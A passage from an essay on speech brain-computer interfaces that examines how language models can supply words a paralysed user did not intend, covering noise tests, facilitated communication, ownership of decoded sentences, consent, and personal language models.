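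Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping the BLEU Trap*, ran the noise test on newer systems. One of them, GLIM, was designed to work without teacher forcing, yet it still wrote fluent sentences beginning "He was" when given pure noise. The researchers' own system, SemKey, produced gibberish. They consider this the right response, and for a communication device it surely is, because a listener can tell that gibberish is not a message.

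A system can depend on the signal and still recover very little from it. With real EEG, SemKey reproduced 2.7% of the meaningful words in the original sentences. Its output was closer in meaning to the correct sentence than to 23 others in 16.2% of cases, against 4.2% by chance. But a system that only sorted sentences into four equally common types and then guessed within the type would score about 17%. SemKey predicts fairly well whether a sentence is a film review or a factual biography, and whether its tone is neutral, so it may be detecting what kind of sentence a person is reading and little about the wording.

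A system can also easily treat random numbers differently from real recordings, because they don't look like EEG. A stricter control would use a real recording of the same person reading a different sentence. If the output still resembled the original sentence, the resemblance would have to come from something other than the recording.

The most favourable evidence for EEG comes from Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Is EEG-to-Text Feasible in Real-World Scenarios?*. They first tested eight models on the standard reading data and again found no meaningful difference between the results from EEG and from noise. They suspected that the data was the problem, because a person's EEG changes from day to day and the standard collection doesn't have the same person repeat a sentence across sessions. So they recorded two volunteers over eight days as they read sentences and then silently recalled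 them. Each sentence was repeated either 4 or 16 times.

On these recordings, all eight models scored higher with real EEG than with noise, but on a test that didn't require them to write text. Each model turned a recording into a list of numbers, and the researchers measured how well that list correlated with one representing the meaning of the correct sentence. The correlations were 0.09 to 0.17 for real EEG and 0.01 to 0.07 for noise. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the repetitions. When they had the models write text, EEG and noise again scored about the same.

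This is reasonable evidence that EEG carries some information about the sentence a person has in mind, but the result is far short of a device that could say something new on that person's behalf. Zhang and colleagues roughly project that matching the quality of machine translation would take about 700 repetitions of each sentence.

### Why these results don't apply to implants

The evidence from implants is very different from the EEG results, which sometimes make people suspicious of brain decoding in general. Without any language model, Moses and colleagues' system identified single words from a set of 50 with 47% accuracy, compared with 2% for guessing. The language model alone got more than nine words in ten wrong.

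The tests also differ in that nobody gives the decoder the correct previous words in a live session. The language model's training data may include similar sentences, but the model has no information about which one Harrell is reading. If the decoder ignored the signal, it would produce the same few likely sentences whatever the prompt was. It can get more than 99% of words right across many different prompts only if nearly all the information that distinguishes one prompt from another comes from Harrell.

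The EEG systems also have a fluent language model write the sentence, so it can keep writing even when the signal contains nothing. In Harrell's system, the phonemes limit what the language models can invent, though the "sentences" produced during sleep show that they don't prevent invention entirely. Generative error correction loosens that limit, so any team adding it to an implant should probably run a noise test first.

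A good result on prompted sentences is an average. It shows that the implant as a whole depends on the speaker, but not whether a particular word in yesterday's conversation came from the signal or from the prior. The noise test has the same limitation, because a decoder could produce gibberish from pure noise and still replace a rare word with a common one whenever the signal is weak.

### Who was typing in facilitated communication?

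People have misjudged who wrote a sentence even when no computer was predicting the words. In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports the hand, wrist or arm of a disabled person, often an autistic person who doesn't speak, while that person points to letters or types. The method spread quickly in the United States in the early 1990s because people who had seemed to have little language began to spell out fluent, personal messages. Many facilitators believed they were only steadying a hand. The mistake could have serious consequences, since some messages contained accusations of abuse against relatives.

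In facilitated communication, a facilitator supports a disabled person's hand or arm while they type. Researchers tested which of the two was choosing the words by giving them different information. In *An Experimental Assessment of Facilitated Communication* (1993), Wheeler, Jacobson and colleagues tested 12 people and 9 facilitators. Each partner saw a picture of a familiar object, sometimes the same as the other's and sometimes different, but couldn't see the other's picture. When the pictures differed, the only correct names typed were for the one the facilitator had seen. Other blinded tests had similar results, and in 2018 the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association advised against using the method because the evidence showed that facilitators wrote the messages.

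A language model under teacher forcing is in much the same position as a facilitator who has seen the picture. It is given all or most of the answer, so its fluent output is no evidence that anything came from the person. In Harrell's prompted tests, by contrast, he can see the sentence but the language model isn't given it. The tests are in effect a blinded check of whether the words come from him, and his implant passes easily.

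He can also rate and reject sentences without relying on the speech decoder, using his eyes or a cursor that he controls through a separate decoder with no language model. Someone who can type only with a facilitator's help has no such protection, because any objection would go through the same facilitator.

The sentences Harrell makes up himself remain untested. The researchers told their reviewers that they couldn't reasonably ask him what he meant every time the decoder made a mistake, which is fair when there are tens of thousands of these sentences. A version of the picture test would be much less work for him. He could describe a few dozen pictures that only he can see, in his own words and without correcting the screen, and someone else could try to identify each picture from the decoded description. This wouldn't reveal every wrong word, but it would measure how much of his meaning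 gets through when he chooses his own words.

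## When is a sentence completed by a machine the speaker's own?

A decoder's output is harder to check in ordinary conversation than in a description of a picture, because people often begin to talk before they have settled on their words. When a decoder finishes such a sentence, there may be no exact original to compare with the result. Maslen and Rainey (2020), in *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, argue that the speaker can still own the sentence. They were writing about speech brain-computer interfaces then under development, and much of the later work on the ethics of these devices builds on their account.

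### Accuracy without an exact original

Maslen and Rainey distinguish technical accuracy from semantic accuracy. A device is technically accurate if each stage, from recording brain activity to estimating mouth movements to producing sound, faithfully passes on what it received. This doesn't guarantee semantic accuracy. For example, if a speaker attempts "sculler" indistinctly, the electrodes and the phoneme network may register the unclear vowel correctly, but the language model may then change the word to "scholar".

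A speaker can easily judge semantic accuracy for a single word. Maslen and Rainey doubt that there is always a definite answer for continuous speech, because speakers often have only "hazy intentions". They know roughly what they want to do, such as agree or object, but haven't chosen the words. Suppose a speaker wants to gently discourage a friend from selling her house. Either "I'd wait a year" or "are you sure?" would do. If the decoder displays one of these after an unclear attempt, the speaker may be satisfied without knowing whether they were about to say it.

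Sometimes a speaker means something exact, such as a phone number or a dose of medicine. People can also recognise a wrong word when they can't find the right one, as when a name is on the tip of the tongue. Harrell's remark about trying to get the exact right word suggests that he is often in one of these positions. A decoded sentence can therefore be plainly wrong even when nobody, including the speaker, could write down the right one.

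### Three kinds of control

Maslen and Rainey describe three kinds of control, which they adapt from earlier work on brain-controlled devices. Executory control is control over whether to say something. Guidance control is control over the wording while the sentence is under way. Veto control is the power to stop a sentence that has already begun.

They think guidance control matters more for speech than for movement, and compare a speech BCI with a brain-controlled wheelchair. The wheelchair's user gives four commands (forward, stop, left and right) by performing four mental tasks, which the system distinguishes using electrodes on the scalp. The chair avoids obstacles by itself. Someone who wants to reach the other side of the room probably doesn't mind which path the chair takes, so the automation saves effort with little loss. A speaker usually does mind which words are used, because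 "I disagree", "I'm not sure about that" and "rubbish" all express an objection but give a listener different impressions of the person objecting. A speaker also can't select a sentence in advance, as one might select a destination, without first forming the words.

Some speech is mainly a way to get something done. A person who wants the light switched off may not care how the request is phrased. In a review of this literature, *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs*, Van Stuijvenberg, Samlal and colleagues (2024) suggest that designers first decide whether a device is for self-expression or for practical messages. They add that the same user may want fast, loosely controlled speech while getting dressed with a carer's help and much tighter control when discussing an operation.

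Maslen and Rainey also contrast speech BCIs with predictive texting. Someone writing a text message sees each predicted word and can reject it, and the message isn't sent until the writer presses "send". The devices they had in mind would speak continuously, with no draft. Harrell's system is closer to texting than they expected, because he sees each sentence before the synthetic voice reads it aloud.

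Reviewing a finished sentence gives the speaker executory control over it, but guidance control would require a way to adjust the wording as it emerges. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues find that nobody has a clear design for this. The speaker would need continuous feedback, which would probably require faster decoding. Faster decoding would probably rely more on prediction, so trying to give the speaker more control could increase the language model's influence on the wording.

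In *Recommendations for promoting user agency in the design of speech neuroprostheses*, Sankaran, Moses and colleagues (2023) think that critics worry too much about language models. They define agency as the ability to author and transmit messages that carry out one's intentions. They argue that without a language model, current decoders make so many errors that the output often fails to carry out those intentions, so adding the model brings the output closer to what the user wanted. For example, without the language model, the device used by the man with the 50-word vocabulary got most of the words wrong, which left him with little control over what it produced.

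This reply is persuasive for the average sentence but weaker for unusual messages, as in the example where the most accurate decoder displayed "I'm comfortable" every evening and never "I'm in pain". Sankaran and colleagues also limit the argument to models that work like autocorrect. They accept that a model that completes sentences ahead of the user might reduce control in exchange for speed, and they would let each user decide how much control to give up.

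### Can an implant voice a private thought?

Executory control fails when the device speaks although the person hasn't decided to. The nonsense that Harrell's decoder displayed while he slept is a fairly harmless case. Rainey (2022), in *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity*, imagines a more embarrassing one. A person with a speech BCI sits through a long conference talk and thinks "when will this end?", and the device says it aloud. In one version the thought is involuntary, and in another the person thinks it deliberately but means to keep it private. In both, the device reproduces the words perfectly but makes its user seem rude.

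Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025), in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*, investigated how close real implants are to doing this. Their four participants, including Harrell, had electrodes in the part of the brain that controls movement. Imagined words produced patterns of activity similar to those of attempted words, but weaker. Decoders trained partly on imagined sentences had word error rates of 14 to 33% for three participants with a 50-word vocabulary, and 26 to 54% for two of them with a 125,000-word vocabulary. The participants preferred imagining speech to attempting it because it took less effort.

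Two years earlier, Sankaran and colleagues had argued that private thoughts were very unlikely to show up in brain areas devoted to movement. The new results show that this was too optimistic. Even a decoder trained only on attempted speech could decode imagined sentences better than chance. In another task, participants counted shapes of a certain colour in a grid, without being told to count in words. A decoder limited to number words produced numbers that tended to rise as the count went on.

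But Kunz and colleagues couldn't decode intelligible sentences from free thought. When they asked people to think about something like a favourite film quotation, the output was mostly gibberish. So the conference scene remains fiction for now. Electrode placement probably still matters too. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* (Ienca, 2026) discusses a recent argument by Sankaran and Chiong that decoding attempts to speak threatens privacy less than decoding meaning from wider areas of the brain, which are active whether or not a person intends to communicate.

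Kunz and colleagues tested two safeguards. Attempting a word and imagining it differ in overall brain activity as well as in strength, so the researchers trained a decoder to treat imagined speech as silence. On recorded data, this blocked imagined sentences without making attempted ones less accurate, but the researchers haven't yet tried it live. For people who prefer to communicate by imagining speech, the researchers tested a password that the user says silently to switch the decoder on. According to Michigan Public's *These brain implants speak your mind*, they chose "Chitty Chitty Bang Bang" because it is distinctive and rarely comes up in conversation. In live tests with one participant, the system detected whether she had used the password with 98.75% accuracy.

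Nita Farahany, a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University, objects in the same report that such safeguards require more control over our thinking than we may have. This seems a fair criticism of the password. Once it has unlocked the decoder, the decoder could also output a stray thought that occurs between two intended sentences. A decoder that ignores imagined speech avoids this problem, but its user has to go back to attempting to say every word, which is more tiring.

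### The test of ownership

Control makes the words more likely to be the speaker's own, but Maslen and Rainey don't think it settles the question. They ask what the speaker would think of the sentence if she reflected on it critically, knowing that the device had influenced it. She owns the sentence if she would endorse it as fitting her character, by which they mean her values, desires and beliefs over time. A sentence that doesn't fit is still hers if she could give other reasons for endorsing it. For example, a lifelong pacifist who announces that she supports a war owns the statement if she can explain what changed her mind.

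The speaker doesn't have to reflect in this way every time. A greeting that the device predicted from the speaker's habits easily counts as the speaker's own, just as most of what people say is theirs even when they gave it little thought.

On this account, semantic accuracy isn't sufficient for ownership. The device at the conference reproduced "when will this end?" word for word, but the listener might not stand by the thought, just as people sometimes disown things they have said aloud. Semantic accuracy isn't necessary either. We say "you took the words out of my mouth" about a sentence someone else composed, and a speaker could adopt a decoder's phrase in the same way. Maslen and Rainey suggest that having said and endorsed similar things in the past could be enough for ownership, which would matter a great deal for a model trained on someone's own words.

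They also distinguish ownership from the feeling of having acted. Users of robotic arms can feel estranged from a movement even when they are satisfied that the arm did what they intended. Conversely, a speaker might feel that she produced a sentence but reject it on reflection.

The test is quite permissive about everyday matters. Suppose a woman tries to ask for coffee and the device produces a request for tea. She likes both, tea is in character for her, and she may well drink it without complaint. Maslen and Rainey could reply that accuracy and ownership are separate assessments, so she can own a request that was wrong. That is consistent, but then a developer can't aim for ownership alone. A decoder could keep producing sentences that its user would be content to have said but that often aren't what she was trying to say.

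### Responsibility for speaking and blame for the words

Maslen and Rainey separate ownership from responsibility, which depends on how much control the user had and what she could foresee. Suppose someone knows that her device sometimes produces offensive errors but leaves it on during a meeting, and it produces an insult aimed at a colleague. She may be to blame for leaving the device on, and might owe her colleague an apology for that, but she isn't to blame for the content of the insult if she neither intended nor endorses it.

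It is hard to decide how much weight to put on foresight. Every user of a current speech BCI can foresee some errors, since even Harrell's decoder makes frequent mistakes at home. If that were enough to make users responsible for whatever came out, they would take a risk that other people don't take every time they spoke. Maslen and Rainey require the possibility of error to be "sufficiently foreseeable", but they don't say how foreseeable that is. The standard should probably be fairly lenient for someone who can avoid the risk only by staying silent.

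Rainey (2022) argues that users don't own every sentence a device produces just because they own the device. They also need a way to disavow a sentence or clarify what they meant by it. During a talk, for example, "When will this end?" could express boredom, hunger or impatience to ask a question. Rainey suggests giving users a "first listen" so they can check a sentence before anyone else hears it. Clarifying afterwards is harder, because the explanation has to go through the same decoder, and the person giving the talk may be offended long before it arrives. Listeners also can't easily distinguish a genuine disavowal from one by someone who meant the remark and regrets it.

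### Endorsement after hearing the sentence

People sometimes find out what they think by hearing themselves say it. Maslen and Rainey recognise that this complicates their account. If a decoder supplied part of a sentence, it may also have partly caused the speaker's belief that the sentence expresses her view. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues imagine a user who responds "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!" to a slightly wrong sentence.

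In *Auditory feedback of one's own voice is used for high-level semantic monitoring* (2014), Lind, Hall and colleagues had 78 Swedish speakers name the colours in which words appeared on a screen. The words were names of colours, so "grey" might appear in green. The participants wore headphones that blocked out their own voices. Four times during the test, the researchers played participants a recording of themselves saying "grey" just as they said "green", or the other way round, and then asked, "What did you say?"

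When the timing was close, participants detected only about a third of the swaps. In 85% of the undetected swaps, they believed they had said the word they heard, even though they had just said a different one and the correct answer had been on the screen.

The detailed results are less worrying for Maslen and Rainey than the headline figure. In 38.5% of the undetected swaps, participants reported the word they had heard. In another 46%, they thought they had made a slip and either corrected it aloud or gave the right answer when asked. In these cases they still knew the right word, although they were mistaken about which word they had said.

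A conversation usually has no right answer, so a speaker with only a vague idea of what he meant would have less reason to reject a wrong sentence. But the effect depended on timing. Participants detected more than half of the swaps when the recording was slightly early or late. Harrell's finished sentences arrive more than a second after he stops speaking, from a device he knows makes mistakes. Lind and colleagues say they don't know how far their results apply to everyday speech. Experiments on whether writing assistants change people's opinions test a similar effect more directly.

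Maslen and Rainey have two good replies. One is that their test already requires the speaker to take the device's influence into account. A user who remembers that the decoder may have supplied a phrase can ask herself whether she would have chosen it. This is some protection, but she knows about the influence only in general, because the screen doesn't show which words came from the signal and which from the language model.

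The other reply is that our words always have mixed origins. A friend finishes our sentence, we say "exactly", and nobody concludes that the view isn't ours. If the speaker endorses a sentence now, it seems too strict to require that she would have come up with it on her own.

This second reply is convincing for a single sentence, but less so for the many thousands that someone like Harrell produces. Friends finish our sentences in different ways, whereas one language model leans towards the usual phrase every time. A speaker could sincerely accept each small change and gradually come to talk, and perhaps think, more like the model. The test compares a sentence with her character, including what she has said before, so the sentences she had already accepted would make later ones pass more easily. This is only a conjecture about long-term use, and Harrell, who often corrects or rejects sentences,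 doesn't sound like someone who has stopped noticing the difference.

A more practical problem is that a listener can't observe what a speaker would endorse on reflection. If a device says "I never want to see her again", the people in the room have to decide what to do before the speaker has reflected on it. Maslen and Rainey answer that they are explaining what makes a sentence the speaker's own, and that being sure of it is a separate matter. That is fair, since a sentence can be the speaker's own even if nobody can confirm it on the spot.

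Listeners can ask the user to confirm a sentence. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues recommend follow-up questions and some allowance for later corrections, but say conversation partners shouldn't keep doubting a user who has repeatedly confirmed what he or she said. Harrell's ratings are another form of confirmation, but he makes them during a conversation and is mainly judging whether the words are right, not whether he would endorse the sentence after thinking about it.

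### Choosing words to suit the device

In the cases so far, the machine changed the sentence after the speaker tried to say it. Rainey (2023), in *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices*, describes how it can also change what the speaker tries to say. Suppose a user wants to say "That's some seriously strong espresso" but knows that the device makes unpleasant "s" sounds, and so settles for "What a powerful little coffee". The decoder reproduces this perfectly, so a researcher comparing the attempted sentence with the output would find no error.

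In a stranger example, the user has learned that the device produces "Let us know what you think" most clearly when he or she imagines saying "Lettuce no watch youth ink". The listener hears a normal request for an opinion, but the user silently recited nonsense to produce it. In both examples, the user's reasons for operating the device in a certain way differ from the user's reasons for saying something. Rainey concludes that endorsement "may only go so far". The user can endorse the coffee sentence as the best one available while still preferring the one about espresso.

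The two examples don't seem equally serious. If imagining nonsense produces exactly the request the user wanted to make, the user seems to have lost nothing. The coffee example involves a real loss, though a familiar one. People speaking a foreign language avoid constructions they can't manage, and people who stammer often avoid words that begin with difficult sounds. We don't usually say that their sentences belong to someone else. The coffee drinker also knowingly chose the compromise, and so has a better claim to the sentence than a speaker who didn't notice that the decoder had replaced a word.

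Repeated over years, though, such compromises could narrow what a person says, and no one could detect this from accuracy figures. Harrell's trouble with very short sentences would give anyone in his position a reason to pad out a blunt "no". We can't tell from a transcript whether a speaker is naturally wordy or has learned to be wordy for the decoder.

Rainey asks listeners to interpret synthetic speech more charitably and to treat it as a new way of communicating, modelled on ordinary speech but different from it. This is sensible when the output is odd, because a listener who hears "powerful little coffee" can ignore the phrasing and get the point. But charitable listeners also guess what the person probably meant, and they may favour the same conventional reading as the language model. Preece's interpreters, who made his swearing more polite, may well have thought they were being charitable.

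### Consent and testimony

In most conversation, a sentence is good enough if the speaker would be happy to accept it as their own. Maslen and Rainey accept that important decisions need a higher standard, and that procedures for verifying a person's wishes should err on the side of caution. Consent to medical treatment is the obvious example. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues note that researchers also hope to use speech BCIs to enable people who are almost completely paralysed to give consent again, and some of these people's decisions will be about whether to continue life support.

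A woman who has told her family for years that she would refuse a ventilator might change her mind when the time comes. If she tries to say "I do want it" and the screen shows "I don't want it", she wouldn't endorse that sentence. But her doctors and relatives can only estimate what she would endorse from what they know of her, and the sentence fits her character. The better they know her, the less likely they are to question it. To be valid, her consent or refusal has to be the decision she is making now, even if it is out of character.

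Asking her to repeat the answer may not help. If the decoder confused the two answers at random once in 20 attempts, it would make the same mistake twice in a row only once in 400. But an error caused by the prior isn't random. The decoder that never displayed "I'm in pain" would have given the same wrong answer every time, and everyone present would have become more confident in that answer.

The confirmation should therefore come through a channel that doesn't depend on the language model. Sankaran and colleagues propose a separate, highly reliable signal for endorsing high-stakes messages. It could be an eye movement or an attempted hand movement, which the same implant can distinguish from attempted speech. Harrell can already do something similar with his eyes or his cursor. A doctor could also ask the question in two opposite forms, so that a consistent patient would answer "yes" to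 one and "no" to the other. A patient who answered "yes" to both would need more time and perhaps a different method.

Testimony is harder, because any detail in a witness's account can be crucial. A single "yes" at the end wouldn't reveal that the decoder had changed "I saw them" to "I saw him" halfway through, so the witness would have to confirm every sentence. In a statement of 200 sentences, a decoder as accurate as Harrell's is at home would get about 94 at least partly wrong. Correcting them at 62 seconds each would take more than an hour and a half, in addition to the time spent speaking and checking. That seems acceptable for evidence that could send someone to prison, provided the court allows the time and lets the witness rest.

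A higher standard can also be unfair to the people it is meant to protect. If a hospital accepts a patient's decoded "yes" at once but demands three confirmations of a "no", it makes refusing treatment harder than agreeing to it. Staff should ask for the same confirmation for either answer and act on the answer once the patient has confirmed it.

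## Does training the model on the person's own words solve the problem?

Many of the errors described so far happen because the decoder's prior comes from other people's sentences. The decoder chooses "scholar" over "sculler" because most people seldom mention rowers, though a retired rower may mention them every day. An obvious remedy is a personal model, a language model adapted to one person's past words. It should help with words the person often uses, but it also favours what they have said before over anything new.

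### Three ways to make a personal model

Developers can fine-tune a language model by continuing its training on someone's emails, messages or transcripts until its predictions shift towards that person's habits. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, cite earlier work in which this was effective. But Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me If You Can?*, point out that most people can supply only a few samples of their writing, and that keeping a separate model for every user is expensive. Putting the samples in the prompt is cheaper and leaves the model unchanged.

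Developers can also mix the predictions of a personal model and a general one:

**P = a·P(person) + (1 − a)·P(general)**

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the personal model's share of the mixture. Suppose that in "my brother was a ...", the general model gives "sculler" a probability of 1 in 1,000 and "scholar" 10 in 1,000. A model of the rower's own messages gives "sculler" 20 in 1,000 and "scholar" 2 in 1,000. With a = 0.2, the mixture gives "sculler" 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 in 1,000, and "scholar" 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.4 in 1,000. "Scholar" is now less than twice as likely as "sculler", rather than ten times as likely, so at λ = 1 a signal that favours "sculler" by 3 to 1 is enough to select it.

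Mixing limits how much probability a word can lose. Even a word the person has never used keeps at least 1 − a of its general probability, which is 80% in this example. Fine-tuning and prompting don't guarantee this minimum.

Training on the person's own words probably helps most with names. Once developers add the names of a user's friends to the vocabulary, a personal model can give them sensible probabilities. It can do the same for dialect, such as the Scottish "outwith" (outside), and for family jokes, such as calling the hospital lift "the submarine". The person has said all these words before and will probably say them again.

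### Can a model imitate someone's style?

Wang and colleagues tested how well language models could imitate more than 400 ordinary writers of emails, news articles, blogs and forum posts. They gave each model five samples of a person's writing and a summary of something else that person had written, and asked for a new text in the same style. Other software then judged whether the same person could have written it. The models did fairly well on news and email but struggled with blogs and forums, where they often wrote in a generic tone. Adding more samples helped only a little.

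Gupta and Ishihara repeated the exercise with six models available in January 2026, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT 5.2. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers whose style was unusually consistent, which should have made the task easier. They used software to measure the stylistic distance between texts. Real reviews by the same person were 0.20 apart on average and reviews by different people 0.37, so they counted an imitation as successful if it came within about 0.26 of the original author. Most models still had difficulty meeting this threshold. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than human writers repeat themselves.

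Newer models may do better, and so might fine-tuned ones, since both studies relied on prompting. A decoder also has an easier job than these models did, because it only has to rank candidates that already fit the signal, not write a convincing review from nothing. Even a poor imitation of someone's style could help it choose the right name. The copying is more worrying, because a model can sound like someone by reusing old phrases, whether or not they fit what the person wants to say now.

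*PersonaMail* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is an email tool that learns from what people change. In preliminary interviews, one person complained that chatbots always open with "I hope this message finds you well", which the person always replaced with a personal greeting. PersonaMail lets users save such changes and apply them again. Sixteen people who tested it rated its drafts 5.8 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for a standard chatbot, and reusing saved preferences cut the time needed to set up later emails by 58.5%. These results measure quality and effort, not whether the emails sounded more like their senders. But an edit is useful evidence for a personal model because it records both the phrase the person rejected and the one they preferred.

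### Predicting what someone would say

A digital twin, or digital duplicate, is a model that answers new questions as a particular person would. A decoder that had a personal model but received no signal from the person would in effect be a digital twin. Studies of digital twins therefore give some idea of how well a personal model can predict what people want to say, as opposed to how they say it.

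Park and colleagues built such simulations from interviews with real people. Because people don't always give the same answer twice, the researchers divided each simulation's accuracy by how consistently the person repeated their own answers two weeks later. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that, on a large US social survey, the simulations scored 0.83 with the interview alone and 0.74 with demographic facts alone. The simulations could therefore get most of that score without using anything the person had said in the interview.

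Other results are mixed. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives an accuracy of 71.7% for a set of digital twins built from more than 500 answers per person, which is about 88% of the accuracy people achieve when they answer the same questions again. The twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers looked for. *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (2026) cites a recent finding that twins with extensive survey data were no more accurate than simple demographic personas.

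High accuracy also doesn't mean that a model's predictions are personal, since it can score well by giving the most common answer for everyone. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore measures how well digital twins predict the differences between people's answers to each question. Twins built from detailed personal data did better than simpler personas, but their answers still correlated with the real ones only about as strongly as height correlates with intelligence.

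Conversation gives a decoder far more context than a survey question does, so these figures aren't direct estimates of decoding errors. They still suggest that a personal model is a poor substitute for a clear signal when someone is giving an opinion.

A personal model can also make errors harder for listeners to notice. Gupta and Ishihara mention criminal cases in which perpetrators sent text messages in their victims' style to mislead investigators. A decoder's mistakes could be convincing for the same reason, even though nobody intends to deceive. If a retired teacher has always called people "my dear", her family may not question "my dear, I'm quite comfortable", even if she was trying to say that she was in pain. In a noise test, a decoder with a personal model might produce sentences that her family would recognise as typical of her, so recognising her style couldn't show that she was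 the one speaking.

### Does past endorsement carry over?

Maslen and Rainey suggest that past endorsement can be enough to make a sentence the person's own, even when the device mostly predicted it. This gives a reason to worry less about who produced the words.

Training the model on the person's own words is a convincing solution for habitual phrases. A man who has ended every phone call for forty years with "mind how you go" doesn't choose the words afresh each time. The farewell is still his if the decoder recognises the first word and fills in the rest.

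Past endorsement doesn't make a sentence someone's own if they would reject it now. Maslen and Rainey's test is whether the speaker would endorse the sentence on reflection. What they endorsed before is good evidence of that, but it can go out of date.

A model trained on a person's past writing can guess wrong after grief or illness changes what they want to say. A widower's old messages are full of "we", so the model may turn an indistinct "I'm fine" into "we're fine". Someone who loses their speech to ALS will have written most of their emails before the diagnosis, when they rarely needed to mention breathing masks or carers. A man who joked about everything in those emails may now want to say that he is frightened.

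The effect is easiest to calculate for a change of mind, as when the woman who had always said she would refuse a ventilator now tries to say "I do want it". Suppose the general model assigns equal probability to "I do want it" and "I don't want it", while a model of her past messages gives them 1% and 99%. With a = 0.5, the mixture gives her new answer 25.5% and her old one 74.5%. At λ = 1, the signal must therefore favour her new answer by about 3 to 1 for that answer to appear on the screen. With a = 0.9, the required ratio is about 16 to 1. With only the general model, her new answer would appear if the signal favoured it even slightly.

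Maslen and Rainey's allowance for changes of mind covers only sentences that the device produces, so it doesn't help here. If the decoder replaces "I do want it", the people around her lose the more informative message. By Shannon's measure, a message with a probability of 1% carries 6.6 bits of information, while one with a probability of 99% carries about 0.01.

AUTOGEN is a favourable case for the argument from past endorsement, because its developers trained it on academic papers they had written and put their names to. Porsdam Mann and Earp argue that such models offer significant benefits for producing prose and, to a lesser extent, ideas, provided that the output is different enough from the source material. It makes sense that the benefits are smaller for ideas, since old papers are a better guide to how someone writes than to what they will think next. Academics can also read and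 revise a draft before publishing it, so they don't have to rely on past endorsement. Someone using a decoder in conversation has much less time to check.

Despite these problems, a personal model would probably be right more often than a general one on most days. It is safest to use it for vocabulary, such as names and dialect, and to give its predictions much less weight when someone is answering a question that matters.

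### When a decoder learns from its own output

Developers might also train a personal model on the decoder's output. Harrell's sentences from home use total nearly two million words, far more than most people could supply. But all of those sentences have already passed through language models, and some are wrong.

In the example of the two evening messages, the person means B ("I'm in pain") on 20 evenings in 100, but because the signal is weak, the most accurate decoder displays A ("I'm comfortable") every time. If developers retrain the prior on those displayed messages, the data contains 100 As and no Bs, so the estimated probability of B falls from 20% to zero. Without the retraining, B would appear again once the signal's reliability rose above 80%, but with a prior of zero, even a perfect signal can't produce it.

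Developers can avoid zeros by adding one to each count. This leaves odds of 101 to 1 against B, which the signal can overcome only if it is right more than 99% of the time. After another 100 evenings, the odds rise to 201 to 1.

It might seem enough to ask the person whether each message was right and discard the wrong ones. But the decoder never displays B, so the person never has a correct B to confirm. The person has to be able to replace A with B:

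| Messages used for retraining | A | B | New prior for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything displayed | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Only messages confirmed as correct | 80 | 0 | 0% |
| Confirmed messages, plus corrections of half the errors | 80 | 10 | 11% |
| Confirmed messages, plus corrections of all the errors | 80 | 20 | 20% |

With full correction, the prior for B stays at its true value of 20%. That is too low for the weak signal to overcome, so the decoder still displays A first every evening. But each correction pairs a recording of brain activity with the message the person really meant. Training on these pairs could make the signal more reliable, and if its reliability rose above 80%, the decoder would start displaying B first. Without corrections, the developers would be teaching the software that brain activity for B means A.

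A decoder that trains on its own output doesn't always lose a message. If the signal is right 90% of the time from the start, the decoder displays B on 26 evenings in 100, including 8 false alarms. Retraining on everything displayed would raise the prior for B to 26%, slightly too high.

### What current implants learn from

Implants need regular retraining because the recorded signals change as electrodes move and brain cells behave differently from day to day. In *Plug-and-Play Stability for Intracortical Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Fan, Hahn and colleagues (2023) tested a decoder on a 69-year-old man with a spinal cord injury, who copied sentences from a screen by attempting to write them by hand. After each sentence, the software retrained the decoder on its own output, which a language model had corrected, without asking him whether the text was right. In monthly sessions over 403 days,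 the word error rate averaged about 6% with this retraining and 27% without any.

Learning from unconfirmed output can work very well. The signal was good, and the software retrained only the network that reads it, using recordings from earlier sessions as well as new ones, and left the language model unchanged. But when Fan and colleagues reanalysed some of the recordings, the error rate was 3.68% after retraining on the software's own output and 2.05% after retraining on the true sentences. These averages don't show whether the extra errors were mostly in unusual words.

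Harrell's system uses more reliable text. Card and colleagues retrain it on prompted sentences and on sentences from his own conversations that he has marked as correct. They warned him that marking wrong sentences as correct could make the decoder less accurate, and he thinks he presses the wrong button less than 1% of the time. He can repeat up to 20 prompted sentences at the start of the day. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* describes a similar use of prompts for a participant who communicates with imagined speech, in which the system learns from each sentence after decoding it. Prompts are useful because the researchers know the correct sentence, whatever the decoder displays.

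Harrell's confirmations and corrections prevent the worst version of the feedback problem, but a milder version could remain. He fully corrected only a little over a quarter of the sentences that the decoder got at least partly wrong. In Card and colleagues' supplement, he estimates that he gets a sentence completely right 30 to 40% of the times he tries to correct it. The sentences he can't fix don't become confirmed examples. If he is right that many of the worst ones come from searching for exactly the right word, the training data will tend to leave out the words he cares most about.

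This could matter because Card and colleagues (2024) found that the decoder was more accurate on words that appeared more often in its training data. The effect is probably small for most words, because the network learns sounds that many words share, and the researchers also found that it could decode words it hadn't seen in training. A personal language model trained only on confirmed sentences would be at greater risk, since it would treat the missing words as ones he seldom uses.

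Corrections also can't recover a sentence that someone never attempts, such as the one about espresso that Rainey's coffee drinker avoided. If the decoder correctly interprets what the user says instead, the user has nothing to correct, and a personal model will learn the substitute as the user's normal way of speaking.

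## What do people who depend on word prediction gain and lose?

Prediction can narrow what people say, but many of those who rely on it could say far less without it. People who type by looking at letters on a screen usually produce fewer than 10 words a minute, according to Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues in *Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (2024). Spoken English can reach 190 words a minute. Frisch, Wade and colleagues note in *It's Complicated* (2026) that some users of augmentative and alternative communication (AAC) manage only about 2.

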